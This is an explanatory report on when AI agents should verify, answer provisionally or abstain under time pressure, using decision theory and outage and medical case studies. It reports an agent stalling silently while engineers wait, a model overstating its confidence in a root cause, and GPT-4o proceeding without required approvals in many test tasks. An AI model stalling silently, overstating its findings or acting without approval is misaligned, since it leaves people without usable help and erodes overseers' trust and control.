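# The cost of silence when an AI must verify before speaking in time-critical settings

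## What does it mean to verify before speaking, and how can silence do harm?

An AI system verifies before speaking when it checks its answer before giving it. The check catches some errors, but it takes time, and in an outage, a medical emergency or a fast-moving market, the people who asked may have to act before the answer arrives. Suppose an online shop's payment service stops working at 2:10 p.m. Within a minute, an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can read logs and run commands on its own) identifies a software update released shortly before the failure as a likely cause. It has not confirmed this, and its instructions are to name only confirmed causes, so it keeps reading logs. At 2:20, the four engineers waiting on a call have heard nothing, and one of them proposes restarting the database.

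The agent is following a verify-first policy, which means it gives no answer and takes no action until it has made a stated check. Such policies have a sound motive, because a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and an agent with access to live systems can act on the mistake by deleting a record or sending a payment that nobody can recall. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, gave seven models 120 simulated tasks in personnel administration and server management, each of which lacked an input, a confirmation or an approval that the task required. With no policy on when to stop, GPT-4o went ahead in 46.7% of them. But the database restart is also an unchecked action, and the agent's silence has made it more likely.

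### Ways to check an answer

Verification is any step that tests a candidate answer before the system gives it. An answer is grounded if the test ties it to evidence the system has looked up or produced, such as a record, a log query or a source. Common checks differ considerably in how long they take and which errors they can catch.

| Check | Rough time | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
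|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a source | One or two seconds per search | Invented facts and references, outdated figures | Mistakes in the source; a sound source that does not fit the case |
| Querying live data | Under a second to a few seconds | False assumptions about the present state of a system | A wrong explanation of a state that the agent has read correctly |
| Running a test | Seconds to hours | Repairs that do not work, numbers that break physical limits | Whatever the test does not exercise |
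| Asking a second model | Half a second to a minute or so | Slips in reasoning, contradictions, overlooked instructions | Mistakes that both models share, facts that neither has |
| Asking a person | Minutes to hours | A wrong goal, a missing permission, circumstances absent from the records | Whatever a tired or hurried person overlooks |

*TADDLE* (2026), which describes an agent that looks for deficient machine-written peer reviews, reports average search times of 1.45 to 1.67 seconds. The agent searched the literature in only about one in twenty reviews, because its designers reserved searches for claims that could not be settled from the paper under review. For live data, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a check that reads a system's state up to five times at half-second intervals, so it ends after two or three seconds. They recommend that such a check be "bounded", meaning that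 the agent makes one limited attempt and then either proceeds or hands the matter to a person. The agent in the payment scene can go on reading logs indefinitely, because its instructions set no time by which it must speak.

Tests catch errors that are hard to notice in fluent text. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on AI in electricity networks, proposes that an agent report a number only if a trusted calculation program has produced it and it has passed its checks. Even then, a forecast with a small average error can violate a network limit, and the agent can miscopy a correct result into its report. These errors can occur independently, so checking for one reveals little about the others.

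Asking another model is the easiest check to add, and the evidence for it is mixed. *AIVV* (2026) describes a system in which several language models review suspected faults in autonomous machines. A single reply took 0.5 to 2 seconds, and the longest chain of reviews took about 6 seconds. The system passed about 5% of its samples to the models in ordinary runs, but roughly half during a complex, fast-changing mission, when there was probably the least time for checking.

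Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, compared several versions of this check. A model can criticise and revise its own answer, or produce several answers and keep the most frequent one. A separate model can also judge the answer, or models can debate it. Checking a single answer once multiplied latency by up to 28.9. More expensive checks did not reliably improve answers, and some reduced accuracy because redundant checks introduced conflicting judgements. In coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks, the answer after the check commonly matched the original in well over half of cases. For those answers, the wait changed only how much confidence a reader could place in them. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, similarly found that giving the checker tools multiplied its cost two to five times without proportional gains. Model-based checking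 was worthwhile mainly where false citations were common or where a person reviewed those the model flagged.

### Latency and deadlines

Latency is the time between a request or an event and the system's response. For a checked answer it covers much more than the check. The smart-grid tutorial defines a "time to verified answer", which adds up three components over every round of the agent's work:

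time to verified answer = Σ (writing time + tool time + checking time)

An agent often cannot predict when it will be ready, because each failed check adds another round. If each round takes 12 seconds, an answer that passes on the first attempt arrives after 12 seconds, and one that passes on the fifth arrives after a minute.

Whether that minute matters depends on the deadline. A deadline is hard when an answer that misses it is worthless, and soft when a late answer keeps some value and loses more of it as time passes. Advice on an order for today's closing auction has a hard deadline. The diagnosis of the payment failure has a soft one, since it still helps at half past two, though less than it would have at a quarter past. (Engineers of real-time systems are stricter with the word. They keep "hard" for devices such as pacemakers, in which a missed deadline is a failure of the whole system,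 and speak of a "firm" deadline where the late result is merely useless.)

Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, drew on work in trauma care and at NASA's Mission Control to describe how delay typically reduces the value of an answer. Under what they call urgency, the value falls from the first moment, as it does when a patient is bleeding internally. Under a deadline, the value holds steady and then drops sharply. Under an uncertain deadline, the value also drops sharply, but nobody knows when. Averaged over all the times the drop might come, the expected value falls steadily, and it falls fastest around the moments when the drop is most likely. The engineers on the call have set the agent an uncertain deadline, because at some point one of them will restart the database, and a diagnosis that arrives a minute later will be worth much less.

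The loss also depends on what happens in the meantime, which Horvitz and Seiver call the default state of control. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), for example, a video game keeps running on the model's previous command while the model works out its next move, so Mario may run into an enemy. In the shop, the default is that customers keep failing to pay.

Trading has the shortest time scale, from fractions of a second to minutes. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a difference of milliseconds can significantly change the profit in high-frequency trading, because exchanges match orders strictly in order of arrival. An AI that took two seconds to run a search, a trivial delay in most other work, would miss the opportunity.

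In medicine, the time available ranges from seconds to hours. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, an experimental program from around 1990 that calculated the probability of a disease while estimating whether further calculation was worth the delay. In a simplified case of a possibly life-threatening breathing problem, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and advised against a dangerous treatment. When the researchers made the condition less urgent, it continued for 40 seconds and gave the same advice, but had now proved that finishing the calculation could not change it. In the urgent case, the complete calculation also supported the early advice, though Horvitz and Rutledge warn that this does not always happen.

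Outages leave responders minutes to hours to act. On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed within 36 minutes, each failure putting more load on the remaining lines, before a blackout cut power across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Thirty-six minutes is enough time for a database query and perhaps a phone call, but not for an open-ended investigation.

A system under time pressure can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving a right one too late. Verifying first reduces the number of wrong answers but makes more of them late. Tests of AI agents mostly count only wrong answers. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for web agents, customer support and coding pause the environment while the model decides, so they don't penalize slow models. *The World Won't Wait* addresses this by testing agents on 180 tasks from six types of game under paused,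 live and accelerated clocks.

The right balance depends on the setting. Kang and colleagues found that in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones, even with simple tactics. In their trading simulation, small, fast models often missed complex market patterns, and their poor decisions cancelled the advantage of speed. A particular check is worth making if its expected gain outweighs the harm from waiting.

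### Answers, abstention and silence

At twenty past two, the agent had four options. A verified answer would have named the update as the cause and cited the test that confirmed it. A provisional answer is one that the system gives before the check is complete and marks as such. The agent could have said that the update was the likely cause, that it had not confirmed this, and that a test would finish in five minutes. An abstention is an explicit statement that the system will not answer or act, for instance because it has no access to the payment logs. The engineers got silence, which is any period in which the people relying on a system receive nothing they can use, whatever the reason. By this definition, the agent was silent even if it ran forty queries in those ten minutes.

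An abstention differs from silence because it lets its receivers stop waiting, and a good one also tells them what to do next. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ask for an "informed abstention", in which the agent names the condition it could not meet and then asks for the missing information, runs one limited check or hands over to a person. Models differ widely in how often they name the condition. When they blocked a risky action without any instruction on how to abstain, Claude Opus 4.6 named it in 95.6% of cases and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 49.2%. The smart-grid tutorial proposes a similar measure, the safe-failure rate, which is the share of runs with failed verification in which the agent withholds its numbers and states the failure and its cause. An agent that always stopped without reporting the failure would score zero.

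### What silence can mean

A silent system may still be checking, may have finished and found nothing to report, or may be broken. The engineers on the call can't tell which, though they should respond differently in each case: wait a little longer, look for the cause elsewhere, or stop relying on the agent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that pauses on purpose looks exactly like one that has crashed unless it records why it paused.

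Computer scientists have long known a stricter form of this problem. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg studied networks with no upper limit on how long messages or computation steps may take. In such a network, no process can tell for certain whether another has crashed or is only "very slow", so several basic coordination problems have no guaranteed solution. Usually, each process sends regular "is-alive" messages, and the others suspect a crash if none arrives within a set time. If one arrives later, they withdraw the suspicion and allow more time in future. Some mistakes are expected with this method, because a time limit short enough to detect crashes quickly can also cause false suspicions of processes that are slow but working properly.

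The Ohio control room shows the harm the confusion can do. FirstEnergy, the company that ran the three lines, used software to alert its staff to changes on the network. The software stalled without warning shortly after 14:14, almost an hour before the first of those lines failed, and the staff took the lack of alarms to mean that conditions were unchanged. At 14:32 a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped, and the FirstEnergy employee who took the call dismissed the report because there had been no alarm. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarm function was still frozen. The technicians first heard of the alarm problem at 15:42, just after the third line had failed.

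An "is-alive" message from that server would have been accurate but no help, because the server was still running and only its alarms had stopped. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, part of a widely used set of monitoring tools, addresses this problem by continuously sending a test alert through the entire alerting system. If the test alert stops arriving, an outside service raises the alarm. Staff who still receive it have better reason to take the lack of other alerts as good news.

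A permanent test alert does not show whether a system is still checking or has found nothing, so the system also needs to report the status of its work. Hospitals have codes for this. In a draft of its rules for exchanging health data, the standards body HL7 (2025) gives separate codes to a test that has no result yet, a preliminary result whose data "may be incomplete or unverified", a final result, a cancelled measurement and a measurement that the laboratory cannot obtain. Another code is used when it is unknown which of the others applies. A doctor who sees "preliminary" knows that there is a result to act on and that it may change. But the codes help only if somebody keeps them current. If an entry has read "no result yet" for six hours, the doctor cannot tell from it whether the laboratory is still working or has lost the sample.

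## When is a check worth the time it takes?

Suppose the agent in the payment scene could spend five minutes testing its suspicion about the software update. Whether it should depends on what the engineers would do with the result. If they can undo the update in seconds and at no risk, they may as well undo it now, and the test would only delay them. If the agent is just as unsure but undoing the update would erase an hour of orders, a test that cleared the update would keep the engineers from losing those orders needlessly.

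### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from a check, and it comes only from the chance that the check will change the decision. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, calculated this gain for a company bidding for a contract (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). The company knows only that the work will cost between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars, say) and that the lowest rival bid will be between 0 and 2. If all values in each range are equally likely, its best bid is 1.25, and its expected profit is 27/96, or about 0.28.

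Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the two unknowns. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96. Learning the rival's bid would raise it by 27/96, which doubles it. That information is worth 27 times as much, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, so the size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of removing it. The rival's bid is more useful to know because the company can then bid just below it, or stay out if it is too low to beat at a profit. Knowing its own cost only lets the company adjust its bid a little.

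No real investigation can be worth more than the clairvoyant's perfect knowledge, so Howard's company should not hire a cost accountant unless the fee is well below 1/96. Someone designing a verify-first policy can likewise rule out every actual check if a perfect one would not justify the wait. These values are averages, though, and a check can do harm on a particular occasion. If the company learned that its costs were high, it would raise its bid, and it might then lose a contract that its original bid would have won at a profit.

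Doctors face a similar choice when they consider ordering a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease that determine whether to test. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only between these thresholds, where the result determines whether the patient gets the treatment.

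A made-up example shows how delay affects the thresholds. Suppose a treatment adds 9 units of health for a sick patient and takes 1 unit from a healthy one. The test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and its risk and delay take 0.1 units from each patient. The doctor should then test when the probability of disease is between about 2% and 44%. If the test is slower and the loss rises to 0.5 units, the range shrinks to between about 7% and 22%. The doctor should now treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease at once instead of testing first.

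People also need time to read what a check has found. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) addresses this problem for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from the ground. If an engine seemed to fail during a critical burn, the engineers had to decide whether to continue. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it down in the ocean. The sensor readings were already in the computer, but each additional one took time to review. Horvitz and Barry count further data as valuable only if they change the best action, and they subtract the loss from the time spent reading them. Accurate and relevant information can therefore have a negative value.

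### Proceed, verify or abstain

An AI agent can also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on facts stored in earlier sessions, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, it should just use the address. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline if it cannot. The address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases, so no score based on the memory alone can determine what the agent should do.

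Wang and colleagues prove that as the loss from an error rises, the best choice can move from proceeding to verifying and then to abstaining. Suppose a fact has a 0.1 probability of being false. Abstaining incurs a loss of 10 units, checking incurs a loss of 1, and acting on the fact if it is false incurs a loss of E. The check gives the right result 90% of the time, whether the fact is true or false.

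Without a check, proceeding costs 0.1 × E on average, and abstaining costs 10. The check confirms the fact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance that the fact is wrong then falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. With probability 0.18 the check contradicts the fact, and the chance that it is wrong rises to 0.09/0.18, or 50%. If the agent acts after a confirmation and abstains otherwise, its expected cost is:

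1 + 0.82 × 0.0122 × E + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8 + 0.01 × E

Checking is better than proceeding when E is above about 31, and better than abstaining when E is below 720.

| Cost of an error (E) | Proceed | Check, then act only if confirmed | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 10 | Proceed |
| 50 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 | Check |
| 500 | 50 | 7.8 | 10 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.8 | 10 | Abstain |

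The upper limit is less obvious than the lower one because people usually assume that higher stakes call for more checking. It exists because this check is wrong one time in ten. When the loss from an error (E) is above 820, even a confirmed fact is too risky to act on, so no result could change the decision to abstain. Between 720 and 820, the result could change that decision, but the gain is too small to justify the time the check takes. Similarly, when E is below 20, no result would stop the agent from acting, and between 20 and 31 the gain is again too small to justify the time. If the check were perfect and took the same time, verifying would be best for every E above 20.

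A check is useful because the agent can drop its plan after a contradiction. Wang and colleagues show that a natural way to score checks, by how much they reduce the risk of the planned action, can never justify one because it holds the plan fixed. With E at 100, for example, the planned action has an expected loss of 10. This loss falls to about 1.2 after a confirmation and rises to 50 after a contradiction, but the average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 10. The score therefore shows no gain from the check, which itself adds a loss of 1.

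### Testing the rule on agents

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that runs after an agent plans an action and before it acts. It lists the facts on which the action depends, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs the check with the highest value. It recalculates after each result and stops when no remaining check is worth running. They tested it three times on 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent sends messages and changes phone settings. In most cases, they had secretly changed something after the agent stored its facts, or made some of the checks unreliable or unavailable.

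| Policy | Harmful action carried out | Agent acted | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| EnvProbe (probes the facts that score highest for importance and doubt) | 49.0% | 87.0% | 2.02 | 74.5% |
| CTA (weighs each query against its price) | 63.6% | 96.9% | 0.12 | 67.7% |
| AMV-Static (chooses its checks in advance) | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
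| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

A policy of always verifying still let a harmful action through in almost a quarter of cases. It ran every usable check within its limits, then went ahead unless some fact was still unknown or not covered by a check. It had no rule for how much doubt was acceptable after the checks, although some of them were right only 70% of the time. A verify-first policy that requires a check without saying how reliable it must be has the same weakness.

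AMV-Guard let no harmful action through. It acted in only 44% of cases because two thirds of the actions that the agents first proposed would have done harm, and it carried out all of the safe ones. It also completed almost as many tasks as the policy of always verifying, at 38% less cost. The first two columns leave out cases in which the agent's plan was wrong from the start, which no check of stored facts would catch. With those cases included, 7% of runs ended in harm.

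The results depend heavily on the losses entered into the system. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only the stated loss from an error, keeping the action and the evidence the same. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It carried out no harmful actions at the high level. At the medium level, 64.2% of cases ended in a harmful action, the same share as with a version that ignored the size of the loss. An operator (the organisation that deploys the system and sets its limits) that understates the loss from an error will therefore get very little protection.

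An agent can also undervalue checks by assessing them one at a time. To send a text message, it may need to confirm both that the number is current and that the phone has a signal. If it won't send the message without confirming both, either check alone gains nothing. In the development cases, AMV-Guard carried out 17% of the safe actions when it considered only single checks, and all of them when it could also consider pairs.

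In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the savings were smaller and the drawback of indiscriminate checking was clearer. Always checking reduced harmful actions from 19% to 6% compared with never checking, but it also reduced task completion from 35.5% to 11%. AMV-Guard completed 28% of tasks, with harm in 8% of cases. The test had only 100 tasks, so the margins of error are wide.

None of these quantities is clock time. In ToolSandbox, each task has a budget of four units, and a check typically uses one, or three if it is more reliable. A one-unit check could take a tenth of a second or an hour, and the simulated world does not get worse in the meantime.

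### Adding the cost of delay

Horvitz and Seiver measure the harm of waiting as the "expected cost of delayed action", which is the value of taking the best action now minus the value of taking the best action later, averaged over everything that might be wrong. The average matters because someone who judges urgency from the most likely diagnosis alone can take too long. In one of their examples, an unconscious motorcyclist most probably has a severe, permanent brain injury, for which an hour's delay makes little difference. But there is also a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, and a patient with such bleeding benefits from reaching a trauma centre quickly.

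A shop can estimate the harm of delay from its lost sales per minute, but a hospital has no such figure readily available. Horvitz and Rutledge obtained theirs by asking an emergency physician to imagine having the illness and to compare treatment after a certain delay with an instant cure that carried some risk of immediate, painless death. The risk at which the two options seemed equally good measured the combined harm of the illness and the delay. The increase in that risk from one delay to a longer one measured the harm of the extra time. They expressed this harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, which let them assign a figure to every second of waiting.

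If we know the price of each minute of delay, we can calculate the break-even wait, which is the longest check still worth making. In a hypothetical example, an outage costs $1,000 a minute. An agent has a guess about the cause, which is wrong with probability 0.3, and acting on a wrong guess costs a further $40,000. If the agent speaks at once and the engineers act on its guess, the expected loss from error is 0.3 × $40,000 = $12,000. A perfect check would avoid that loss, so its expected benefit, B, is $12,000. Since waiting costs $1,000 a minute, the break-even wait is $12,000/$1,000 = 12 minutes.

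This simple version assumes that the outage costs the same in every minute, and that the engineers wait for the agent however long it takes and act as soon as they hear from it. It also assumes that the check never errs and, if the guess is wrong, reveals the right repair, so that the engineers avoid the whole $40,000. If the check caught only half of the wrong guesses and raised no false alarms, its benefit would be $6,000 and the break-even wait would be six minutes. If the engineers could reverse a wrong repair for $4,000, even a perfect check would justify a wait of only 72 seconds.

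The assumption that everyone waits is harder to defend, because people working beside a silent system sometimes go ahead without it. A bypass is a decision made without the system's answer because the answer has not come. Suppose the engineers give up at a constant rate of h per minute and then act on the same guess the agent had. If h is 0.1, they wait ten minutes on average before giving up. Let w be the cost of the outage per minute and T the length of the check in minutes.

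The chance that the engineers are still waiting when the check ends is e^(−hT). The check helps only if they are, so its expected benefit falls to:

B × e^(−hT)

The expected cost of delay also falls, because the waiting ends early if they give up. The average time they spend waiting is the sum, over every moment up to T, of the chance that they are still there. This comes to (1 − e^(−hT))/h minutes, and it costs:

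w × (1 − e^(−hT))/h

At the break-even wait the two amounts are equal. Multiplying both by e^(hT) gives:

B = (w/h) × (e^(hT) − 1)

and solving for T gives:

T = (1/h) × ln(1 + hB/w)

With h at 0.1, this is 10 × ln(2.2), or 7.9 minutes. As h approaches zero, the result approaches B/w, the original 12 minutes. If everyone waits, a ten-minute check gains $2,000 on average. If people give up at a rate of 0.1 per minute, it loses about $1,900 on average, because nearly two times in three they act before the check ends, and the shop pays for the delay without getting the benefit.

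The formula still understates the cost of silence, because it assumes the engineers have the agent's own guess when they give up. In the payment scene they did not have it, and one of them proposed restarting the database. Horvitz and Seiver allow for this with a second measure, the "expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis", which replaces the best later action with the actions people are likely to take. In the invented outage, suppose the engineers' own guess is wrong half the time. Each bypass then adds an expected loss, D, of 0.2 × $40,000 = $8,000, and the w in the formula becomes w + hD.

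| Rate of giving up (h, per minute) | Average time before giving up | Break-even wait if they act on the agent's guess | Break-even wait if they act on their own guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They never give up | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 0.05 | 20 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 0.3 | 3.3 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 1 | 1 minute | 2.6 minutes | 51 seconds |

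If an agent told the engineers its guess at the start, marked as unconfirmed, they would move from the last column to the one before it. This assumes they would still wait as long as before, but they might act sooner once they had a guess.

A constant rate of giving up simplifies the mathematics but is probably unrealistic. If the engineers always waited exactly ten minutes, only checks shorter than that would be worth making. The harm from each minute of delay may not be constant either. Horvitz and Seiver found that trauma patients' chances of survival fall unevenly with time, so how harmful another ten minutes would be depends on how long ago the injury happened, which the paramedics may not know.

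People can sometimes take a holding action, a reversible step that limits harm while somebody checks the facts. Horvitz and Seiver discuss paramedics who can either treat a patient at the scene or drive straight to hospital. Treatment at the scene takes time but can slow the patient's decline, so it is worthwhile if it gains more time than it takes. If the shop could switch to a backup payment provider and reduce its losses to $250 a minute, the break-even wait for patient engineers would rise from 12 minutes to 48.

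### Deciding when to stop

An agent can decide during a check whether to continue. Protos, the program that handled the breathing problem, decided after each step of its calculation whether to take another. Horvitz and Rutledge also tested it on a case of very low blood pressure, caused by either heart failure or a loss of blood volume. Heart failure is treated by removing fluid and a loss of blood volume by adding it, and the wrong treatment can kill. Protos took 115 seconds to prove that treating for heart failure was the better choice, and then recommended it. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, which made the value of that treatment decay eight times as fast, Protos recommended it after 30 seconds, without the proof.

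With this step-by-step method, each step can seem justified even when the total delay is not. Horvitz and Rutledge saw cases in which the next step of calculation kept looking worthwhile while the patient's expected outcome kept getting worse, so they had the program look several steps ahead. An agent reading logs could fall into the same pattern, since one more query might always settle the matter. Setting a limit before the check begins, based on the break-even wait, would at least bound the loss.

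### When the check needs a person

Some facts are known only to the person who gave the agent its task. That person may be busy, and when several agents are running at once, each question delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing fact or do work that does not depend on it. It can also send a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

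Every task has a delay weight, which is the cost of each period in which it remains unfinished. It plays the part that the $1,000 a minute played in the outage. There are also charges for searching, for interrupting the person and for the time the person takes to answer. For an agent that has already asked and has no other work, another search is worthwhile if:

chance of success × (cost of an answer + delay weight × average wait for the person) > cost of the search

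The chance of success falls with every failed search, because each failure makes it likelier that the fact is not in the records at all. In one example, the person is available half the time, the records have a 60% chance of containing the fact, and the penalty for a search is a tenth of the penalty for one period of delay. The agent should stop searching after five failures. Whether it should search before asking depends on the penalty for interrupting. If that penalty is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while the person is away.

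An agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while the person considers the question, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In another of Wang, Liu and Wang's examples, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when one period of work was added, yet asking early was still the best plan. How rarely an agent interrupts people is therefore a poor measure of how well it performs.

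Which question a person should answer first can also depend on which others are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its missing fact probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the other tasks. A rule that scores each task separately can't produce both orders.

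Wang, Liu and Wang proposed a method that calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, then adds up these delays. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its results were on average 0.07% worse than the best possible. Always asking was 31% worse on average, and searching once before asking was 43% worse. Which simple rule did badly depended on the person. Always asking was 6% worse than the best possible when the person was always available, but 60% worse when they were available one period in four.

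They also had language-model agents choose suppliers for a purchasing manager simulated by a script. The table gives the average total cost in the model's units.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Proposed method | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| One period in four | 0.1 | 31.5 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
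| One period in four | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Searching before asking, the rule closest to a verify-first policy, had the highest cost in three of the four settings. When the person was always available, the agents were searching for facts that the person could have told them immediately. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and costs varied widely when the person was rarely available, so the differences in the last two rows are less certain than those in the first two.

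An operator using the method must estimate how often the person will be available. An estimate 0.2 too low raised the worst-case cost to 10% above the optimum. The model also treats every answer and every successful search as correct, and its agents cannot act on a guess and repair the damage later, which engineers may choose to do in an outage.

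## Should an agent finish its checks before it reports on a computer outage?

Engineers dealing with an outage often act on a guess and repair any damage later. They want to restore service as soon as possible, and they can usually find out why it broke afterwards. An agent that says nothing until it has proved the cause may therefore withhold information they could have used.

The response to an outage usually starts with an alarm, which monitoring software raises when errors or delays pass a set limit. Responders then do triage, which means working out whether the problem is real, what has broken and who is affected. Next, they form hypotheses about the cause and test them against logs and measurements. Mitigation is any step that reduces the harm, such as undoing a recent update (a "rollback") or switching to a backup. The root cause is the underlying fault, which can take days to establish.

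### Restoring service without a proven cause

Engineers can often mitigate an outage before they find its root cause because one repair works for many faults. Rolling back an update undoes whatever it broke, even if nobody knows which line of code was to blame. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, Alex Palcuie recommends asking an agent what changed shortly before the trouble began. Claude tends to say it has found the root cause when it has found three possible ones. But if rollbacks are easy, Palcuie would roll back the suspect change and see whether the errors fall, which also tests whether that change was the cause.

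Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a case from the company's system for building and testing software. About 44 tests of a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a new setting that morning, and that switching it off would be safe. An engineer's colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Claude checked that the repair was safe before anyone made it, and checked whether it had worked afterwards.

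Agents can also repair faults that they have misdiagnosed. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on simulated failures in running software and scores diagnosis and repair separately. In one set of runs, an agent called Stratus, running on the model Kimi K2.5, repaired the fault 40.4% of the time but got both the diagnosis and the repair right only 27.4% of the time. It therefore fixed the problem without a correct diagnosis in 13% of runs. In a second set, the gap was 15 points. Such a repair can leave the underlying fault in place to cause another outage, so somebody still has to find it, but customers don't have to wait for that before service is restored.

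### The cost of a wrong first guess

A wrong guess can also lead responders to attempt the wrong repair. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage in six years on 18 November 2025, and its staff at first suspected an attack. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Matthew Prince (2025) explains that the cause was actually a change to a database's access permissions, which made a routine query return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's servers use to recognise automated visitors. The file was then too large for the software that reads it, so the software failed and people trying to reach customers' websites got error pages.

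The query produced a new file every five minutes. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again, which internal faults seldom cause. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on equipment outside the company's network, happened to go down too. Some staff thought an attacker might be targeting both, and they worried in the incident chat about a recent series of attacks that flood networks with traffic.

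| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Staff change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors reach customers' websites |
| 11:32 | Staff begin to investigate |
| 13:05 | Staff make two services bypass the failing software, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the trigger and concentrate on restoring an older version |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing the old one |
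| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The staff began to concentrate on the file two hours and five minutes after the investigation started. Prince does not say how much of this time they spent on the attack theory. They also spent some of it on a storage service whose trouble turned out to be a symptom, so the theory delayed them by at most about two hours.

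A check that could distinguish an attack from a faulty file would have been valuable, because blocking hostile traffic does not fix a file that is too large. The failures followed the file's five-minute schedule, and the permissions had changed 23 minutes before the first errors. An agent looking through recent changes and scheduled jobs might have noticed both clues, though a company of Cloudflare's size makes many changes in any half-hour. Palcuie's colleagues keep a list of major changes across Anthropic for this purpose, and Claude can quickly search it for the period before an incident.

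An agent that stayed silent would not have corrected the Cloudflare staff, who had come up with the attack theory themselves. An agent that reported a possible attack at 11:40 without saying it was a guess would probably have made things worse. But an agent could have reported, without knowing the cause, that the failures came and went every five minutes. That would have been useful immediately because the staff could have tested their theory against it.

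The staff also acted to limit the harm before they were sure of the cause. At 13:05 they used a bypass to move two services to an older version of the failing software, which had the same fault with milder effects. Once they knew the trigger, they tested the old file before sending it to the whole network. A bad file had just brought down that network, so a few minutes of checking its replacement were easy to justify.

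### An investigation at half past two in the morning

Kiro is an AI coding tool from Amazon, and the team that runs its servers uses an agent built on Kiro to triage alarms. Sai Srinivas Somarouthu describes one investigation in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because replies from one of the AI models that Kiro offers were stalling halfway. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that watches the queue starts an agent session for each ticket. The agent went through five stages, labelled orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish, and posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm.

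The agent's diagnosis was that customers were affected and that the cause was either a bug in the live software or a problem with scaling capacity. It had ruled out the other explanations, and it attached its evidence and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer then typed a one-sentence decision on whether to escalate or deal with the bug. So even this agent, which must rule out rival hypotheses before it states a conclusion, reported when it had narrowed the cause to two possibilities, which was enough for a person to decide what to do.

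Somarouthu mentions no message to the engineer before the finished diagnosis. The agent logs every step, so an engineer who opened the log at 2:40 could presumably have followed the work, but the ticket alone would probably have shown an alarm and no assessment. The team had reason to limit the agent's posts. Early versions posted all their working in threads that customers could see, and readers found it a nuisance even though it was accurate. The agent now puts one short post in the visible thread and the details in a separate work log. A brief interim message would fit this arrangement, since the complaint was about the volume of the early posts.

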